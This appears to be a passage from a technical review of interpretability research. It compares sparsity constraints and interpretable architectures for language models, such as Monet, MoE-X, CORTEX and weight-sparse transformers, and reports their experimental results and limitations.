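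The two accounts conflict over how much of an expert's work a single label can describe. On the tokens that experts normally receive, the retest supports Lasy and colleagues, since the labels performed only slightly better than always answering yes. But the retest gave every token equal weight, even those to which the expert contributes almost nothing. A better measure would be the share of an expert's total output, over all its tokens, that comes from tokens matching its label. If 10 per cent of the tokens match but supply 80 per cent of the squared length of its outputs, the expert is a task specialist as far as the model's predictions are concerned. If they supply 15 per cent, the label describes only a small part of what the expert does.

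Zhou and colleagues say that their neuron-level results reconcile the debate over expert specialisation. They found that each expert contains neurons for several domains, in unequal proportions, which largely explains how a router can prefer certain experts for mathematics or medicine even though no expert belongs to one subject. The results don't show whether an expert performs one narrow task or holds many unrelated features, because the nine groups of text are too broad. An expert that only closes LaTeX brackets and one that holds 50 unrelated mathematical features could both count as enriched for mathematics.

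## Building networks whose components are easier to interpret

After ordinary training, a single MoE expert contains neurons for several domains and, as Lasy and colleagues argue, many unrelated features. Some researchers therefore change the network's design before training, so that each component has room for only one feature or common computation has its own dedicated part of the network. Such designs often raise interpretability scores, but most of these scores measure whether a component responds to one thing, not whether other components do the same job. A design can therefore reduce the packing of several features into one component without reducing duplication across components.

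### Sparsity in weights, activations and routing

The word "sparse" covers three different constraints. With weight sparsity, most of the network's weights are permanently zero, so each neuron has few connections. With activation sparsity, only a few neurons are active on any one input. With routing sparsity, only a few experts run on each token, although all their weights can be nonzero. For this reason, *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (Gao, Rajaram and colleagues, 2025) calls mixture-of-experts models weight-dense.

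Suppose eight neurons each read the same eight numbers, which takes 64 weights. The table shows each constraint in turn and omits the router's weights.

| Constraint | Nonzero weights | Weights needed per input | Neurons active per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each neuron keeps two weights | 16 | 16 | Up to 8 |
| Only the two strongest neurons stay active | 64 | 64 | 2 |
| One of four two-neuron experts runs | 64 | 16 | Up to 2 |

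A tight limit on weights also discourages duplication and some kinds of packing. In the bracket example under packing, two features each used all four neurons, which takes at least eight incoming connections. Two connections would be enough if each feature had its own neuron. Duplication also takes extra connections, because a second copy needs its own.

Activation sparsity discourages spreading one feature over four neurons, but it doesn't limit how many unrelated inputs can activate the same neuron. It also doesn't penalize duplication if the copies are active on different tokens, as they are in code and LaTeX.

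Routing sparsity prevents interference between experts that don't run together, as in the toy MoE model, but it doesn't prevent interference inside a single expert. Routing may also increase duplication. If code and LaTeX tokens go to different experts, each expert may need its own bracket feature.

Leo Gao's short post *The difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity* uses "circuit sparsity" to mean that most features in a network have no connection to most other features. Weight sparsity guarantees this if one treats the neurons and residual stream dimensions as the features.

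### A quarter of a million experts per layer

In ordinary MoE models, *The Expert Strikes Back* found that labels for experts were more reliable when routing was sparser. Park, Ahn and colleagues (2025), in *Monet*, took this idea much further and gave every layer 262,144 experts. Storing them all separately would take far too many parameters, so they assembled each expert from two halves. In one version, 512 input halves and 512 output halves combine into 512 × 512 experts:

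Eᵢⱼ(x) = Vⱼ σ(Uᵢx + bᵢ) + cⱼ.

Uᵢ and bᵢ belong to the input half, Vⱼ and cⱼ belong to the output half, and σ is the activation function. The router picks several halves of each kind and runs every combination. If it gives two input halves weights of 0.6 and 0.4 and two output halves weights of 0.7 and 0.3, four experts run, with weights of 0.42, 0.18, 0.28 and 0.12. The router can't run experts (1, 1) and (2, 2) without also running (1, 2) and (2, 1).

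The design therefore makes each expert share its hidden neurons with 511 others and its output weights with a different 511. A second version splits the experts differently but also builds them from shared halves.

The two versions performed slightly worse than dense models. With 1.4 billion parameters, they averaged 46.3 and 47.8 per cent on eight benchmarks, compared with 48.4 per cent for a dense model with 1.3 billion parameters trained on the same amount of data. At about 4 billion parameters, they averaged 50.3 and 51.1 per cent, compared with 52.0 per cent for the dense model.

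Park and colleagues judged interpretability partly by the tokens that activate each expert. One expert activates on "Bay" in "Bayesian" and another on "Bay" in "Bay Area", which suggests that the experts respond to meaning as well as spelling. But the second expert's strongest examples also include "Water" in "San Diego County Water Authority", so its role may be broader than its label, "Bay Areas".

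They also deleted experts to test which domains the model would get worse at. They assigned an expert to a domain if its routing probability there was at least twice as high as in any other domain. On MMLU, deleting a domain's experts lowered accuracy by an average of 2.7 percentage points in that domain and 0.2 points in the other 13. The model answers only about 35 per cent of these questions correctly, and guessing would give 25 per cent, so the 2.7-point loss is about a quarter of what it would take to reduce the model to guessing.

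The results for programming languages were clearer. Deleting a code model's experts for one language lowered the share of problems in that language that it could solve within 100 attempts by 9 to 31 percentage points. The average reduction in other languages was 0.6 to 1.8 points. In a third test, deleting the 4.1 per cent of experts most associated with toxic text lowered the probability of a toxic continuation after toxic prompts from 0.93 to 0.77, without reducing average benchmark scores.

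Park and colleagues describe the knowledge in different groups of experts as mutually exclusive, but they infer this from the small side effects of deletion. Their selection rule already prevents an expert from belonging to two domains. The rule selected an average of 2.2 per cent of experts per domain, or about 31 per cent over all 14, so more than two-thirds of the experts were never deleted in the MMLU tests. Those experts could contain knowledge common to several domains, which the tests didn't measure.

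We would also expect small side effects if a network had duplicated a function, as Csordás and colleagues' networks did when they learned the same addition twice. Because other experts use the same halves, deleting an expert only switches off one combination of halves and leaves its weights in the network.

### Wide experts with few active neurons

Yang, Venhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Mixture of Experts Made Intrinsically Interpretable*, kept the experts large but made their activations sparse. They first trained small language models on written records of chess games, where the position on the board provides known features. For each property of the board, they found the neuron that detected it best, then averaged these neurons' F1 scores to get a measure called coverage. Wider MLP blocks had higher coverage, and sparser activations usually helped too, although the sparsest setting wasn't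 always the best.

An MoE layer is already wide and partly sparse. Eight experts with 2,048 neurons each amount to one MLP block with 16,384 neurons, of which at most 4,096 are active if two experts run. Yang and colleagues' MoE-X uses ReLU inside the experts, which sets negative activations to exactly zero. This reduced the average number of nonzero activations from about 4,091 to 166.

MoE-X also changes the router, which now prefers experts that will have few active neurons. Running every expert to count them would defeat the purpose of routing, so the router estimates the number by treating each expert's incoming weights as draws from normal distributions. The estimate for an expert with D neurons is

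expected active neurons = D × Φ(μ/σ),

where μ and σ are the predicted mean and standard deviation of the neurons' values before ReLU, and Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. With D = 2,048, a ratio of −1 gives 325 active neurons and a ratio of −2 gives 47, so the router prefers the second expert.

The table shows the chess results. Reconstruction measures how well the neurons together recover the position on the board.

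| Model | Coverage | Reconstruction |
|---|---|---|
| Dense | 0.356 | 0.608 |
| Standard MoE | 0.424 | 0.734 |
| MoE with ReLU experts only | 0.418 | 0.829 |
| MoE-X | 0.428 | 0.840 |
| Monet, two versions | 0.312 and 0.283 | 0.528 and 0.482 |

Most of MoE-X's improvement in reconstruction comes from ReLU, and its coverage is almost the same as a standard MoE's. The models use the same number of parameters per token, but the MoE-X layer has four times as many neurons as the dense one, so there are more neurons to pick the best from. In the first set of chess experiments, a dense model with 8,192 neurons per block reached a coverage of 0.53. The two sets of results may not be strictly comparable, but width alone could explain much of the difference between MoE-X and the dense model.

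The scores do avoid one weakness of the probes in *The Expert Strikes Back*, which tested each expert only on the tokens it received. Yang and colleagues multiplied each neuron's activation by its expert's routing weight, so a neuron counts as inactive whenever the router does not select its expert.

Monet scored below the dense model on both measures. Yang and colleagues suspect the cause is that its routing weights depend on one another, which prevents the experts from working independently. The halves that Monet's experts share can't be the only explanation, because PEER, which has a similar router but stores its experts separately, also scored below the dense model.

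On ordinary text, MoE-X performed about as well as a standard MoE. The smaller version had a perplexity of 19.4 on web text, compared with 18.4 for the standard MoE and 22.8 for a dense GPT-2 that uses fewer parameters per token. Automatically written descriptions of its neurons predicted their activity about as well as descriptions of SAE latents did.

None of these scores would reveal duplication. Coverage uses only the best neuron for each property, so ten copies of a feature score the same as one.

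### Experts that run on every token

Load balancing makes it hard for one routed expert to handle computation common to many tokens. If a layer has 64 routed experts and selects six per token, each expert receives 9.4 per cent of tokens when the load is even. A feature present in half of all tokens would then need copies in at least six experts, unless another part of the network computed it.

DeepSeekMoE (2024) therefore added shared experts, which don't have to compete for tokens. Its developers intended them to absorb common knowledge so that the routed experts could specialise. They also made the routed experts smaller and more numerous, to reduce what they called knowledge hybridity, in which one expert covers unrelated kinds of knowledge. Park and colleagues cite the same problem as one reason Monet uses many more experts.

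Later evidence on whether the shared experts capture common computation is indirect. DeepSeek-V2-Lite, a later model with shared experts, still had "standing committees" of routed experts, so some common computation may have remained outside the shared ones. DeepSeekMoE predicted text almost as well with one routed expert as with six, perhaps partly because of its shared experts.

A shared expert can also store unrelated features. It runs on every token, so it can store a feature that occurs only in chemistry or only in French, and the usual training loss doesn't discourage this. Removing the shared expert would then harm performance in every domain, as it would if the expert held common knowledge. To tell these cases apart, a researcher could remove single directions inside the expert and check whether each removal harms performance in several domains or just one.

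### Assigning weights to shared and domain-specific roles

*CORTEX* (Meng, Tang and Wong, 2026) assigns common computation to a shared module inside a dense model. It divides the weight matrices into groups, each belonging to one attention head or one block of MLP neurons. During training, it learns coefficients for each group that sum to 1 and divide the group between the shared module and one module per domain. The method requires a domain label for every training example.

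The assignment depends on how each domain's examples would change the group, as measured by the gradient of the loss. The score for the shared module is the average cosine similarity between the domains' gradients. The score for domain k's module is

‖G_k‖ / Σ‖G_q‖ − average of cos(G_k, G_q) over the other domains q,

where G_k is domain k's gradient and the sum covers all domains. Suppose there are two domains, code and law. If both have the gradient (3, 0), the shared score is 1 and each domain's score is 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, so training moves the group towards the shared module. If code has (3, 0) and law has (0, 1), the shared score is 0, code's score is 0.75 and law's is 0.25, so the group moves towards the code module.

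CORTEX restricts which examples train each weight, so a group in the code module learns mainly from code, but it still runs on every token.

Meng and colleagues tested the method on a 160-million-parameter model with six artificial tasks, and on two existing dense models, Qwen3-8B and Qwen3-32B, with six kinds of text. The table shows how much the loss rose when they removed a domain's module, compared with a model with random, fixed assignments.

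| Model | CORTEX: own domain | CORTEX: other domains | Random: own domain | Random: other domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 160M | 0.190 | 0.006 | 0.010 | 0.009 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.156 | 0.011 | 0.037 | 0.011 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.166 | 0.006 | 0.030 | 0.010 |

The modules are specific to their domains. In a control on the two smaller models, learned assignments were also more specific than shuffled assignments that removed the same total size of weights. This specificity didn't hurt performance, as CORTEX had a lower loss than the best competing method in 10 of the 12 comparisons on real text.

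The evidence about sharing is weaker. Without the shared module, exact-match accuracy on the artificial tasks fell from 97.6 to 95.6 per cent, and every domain module became less specific. The shared module therefore helps, but the specificity score doesn't test whether it holds features that several domains need, because the score covers only domain modules.

Two of the artificial tasks combine others, which allows a partial test of whether the model reuses skills from the domain modules. One requires looking up numbers and then adding them, and the other requires reversing a sequence before a lookup. If the model reused these skills, removing the addition module should harm the lookup-and-add task. But the average side effect is only 0.006. Even if all of it fell on the four pairs of related tasks, it would be about 0.05 per pair, a quarter of the effect on a module's own task. Either the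 common skills are in the shared module, or the combined tasks have their own copies of them. Matching features between the modules could show which explanation is right.

### Transformers with mostly zero weights

Gao and colleagues at OpenAI trained transformers on Python code and, after every training step, set all but the largest entries in each weight matrix to zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero. They also imposed mild activation sparsity, keeping only about a quarter of the activations at each location.

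To measure interpretability, they wrote 20 simple tasks, such as choosing the right quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest circuit that still performed well when every other node (a neuron or a single channel) was fixed at its average activation. Circuits in a weight-sparse model were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with a similar loss on ordinary code. Removing only the circuit severely damaged performance on the task.

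In one circuit that counts brackets, an attention head detects opening brackets and averages this signal over the preceding text, so its output grows with the depth of nesting. A second head then applies a threshold to decide whether to close one bracket or two. The model represents depth as a single feature that ranges from low to high, which was one possible explanation of the neuron in CodeLlama-7b that changed sign with the number of parentheses. Because the first head averages the signal, a long list should dilute it and make the model close too few brackets. Gao and colleagues confirmed this prediction in the full model, and long lists caused the same error in dense models of similar ability.

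Small circuits can still overlap, because two tasks could use the same few nodes. The main components of the quotation-mark circuit have 41 connections to the rest of the network, and the task uses nine of them. The other 32 could serve other tasks. Gao and colleagues found that only some nodes had the same meaning across all the training text. They also found that in harder tasks, a concept was often spread over several nodes that were also used for other things.

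Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tested single weights without choosing tasks first. They removed a weight, found the tokens where predictions changed most, and had a language model write a rule describing those tokens. They then restored the weight only where the rule applied and measured

recovery = 1 − (loss with the rule − intact loss) / (loss without the weight − intact loss).

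If the intact loss is 2.00, the loss without the weight is 2.10 and the loss with the rule is 2.01, recovery is 0.9. The weight passes if recovery is at least 0.75 and restoring the weight everywhere else recovers no more than 0.25.

In Gao and colleagues' model, 15 per cent of the nonzero weights reliably passed on new text. In a matched pair of models trained on simple stories, 9.6 per cent passed in the sparse model and 1.5 per cent in the dense one. Weight sparsity helps, but most nonzero weights in the sparse models still lack a short description that works. Some of them may still have a single role. A rule can't apply to more than half of all tokens, so a weight that does one general job almost everywhere fails automatically.

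### Circuits that pruning can create

Drori (2026), in *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, retrained weight-sparse models on simple stories and mostly reproduced the smaller circuits. But searching for a small circuit could also produce behaviour that the original model didn't have. One nonsense task required "is" after a male name and "when" after a female one. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did this with over 95 per cent accuracy, compared with about 10 nodes for choosing "he" or "she".

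In another task, the model had to choose "him" or "her" to match the first of two names. Drori pruned the model only on sentences where the names had opposite genders, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second name's gender. Many circuits did this and failed when both names had the same gender, although the original model got 81 per cent of those cases right. Some nodes also had a different meaning in the pruned model than in the original.

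Drori blames the pruning method and says the results reveal little about weight-sparse training. The experiments set removed activations to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues replaced them with averages. Drori acknowledges that averages might have produced larger but more faithful circuits. Gao and colleagues had already called their ablation an imperfect test of faithfulness. A commenter on Drori's post who works on parameter decomposition reports similar problems in that field. The commenter recommends removing sets of nodes chosen either at random or to cause damage, as newer decomposition methods do with pieces of the weights.

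### The cost of scaling up

Weight-sparse models take 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Gao and colleagues could not scale them beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights while keeping them interpretable, and they don't expect the method to produce frontier models. Graphics processors work efficiently on full blocks of numbers, so scattered zeros save little time. Monet, MoE-X and CORTEX avoid this problem because their weights are mostly nonzero. The largest version of Monet has only 4.1 billion parameters, though, and the largest MoE-X has only about 555 million active ones.

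Gao and colleagues suggest combining weight sparsity with experts, since routing would limit how many weights a token uses. They also tried linking a weight-sparse model to an existing dense one through learned maps between their activations. When they changed the sparse model's channel for the type of quotation mark and mapped the change to the dense model, the dense model became much more likely to use the other mark. A second experiment, on when a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. These maps could help explain a dense model, but only to the extent that the sparse model computes its answers in the same way.

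Retraining may be unnecessary for some purposes. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that MLP neurons in existing language models are as sparse a set of features as SAE latents, and they use these neurons to trace circuits directly. But the neurons in a small circuit for a chosen task can also have other roles. Only 0.4 per cent of weights in Pythia-70m, a conventionally trained dense model, passed the test of single weights across ordinary text.
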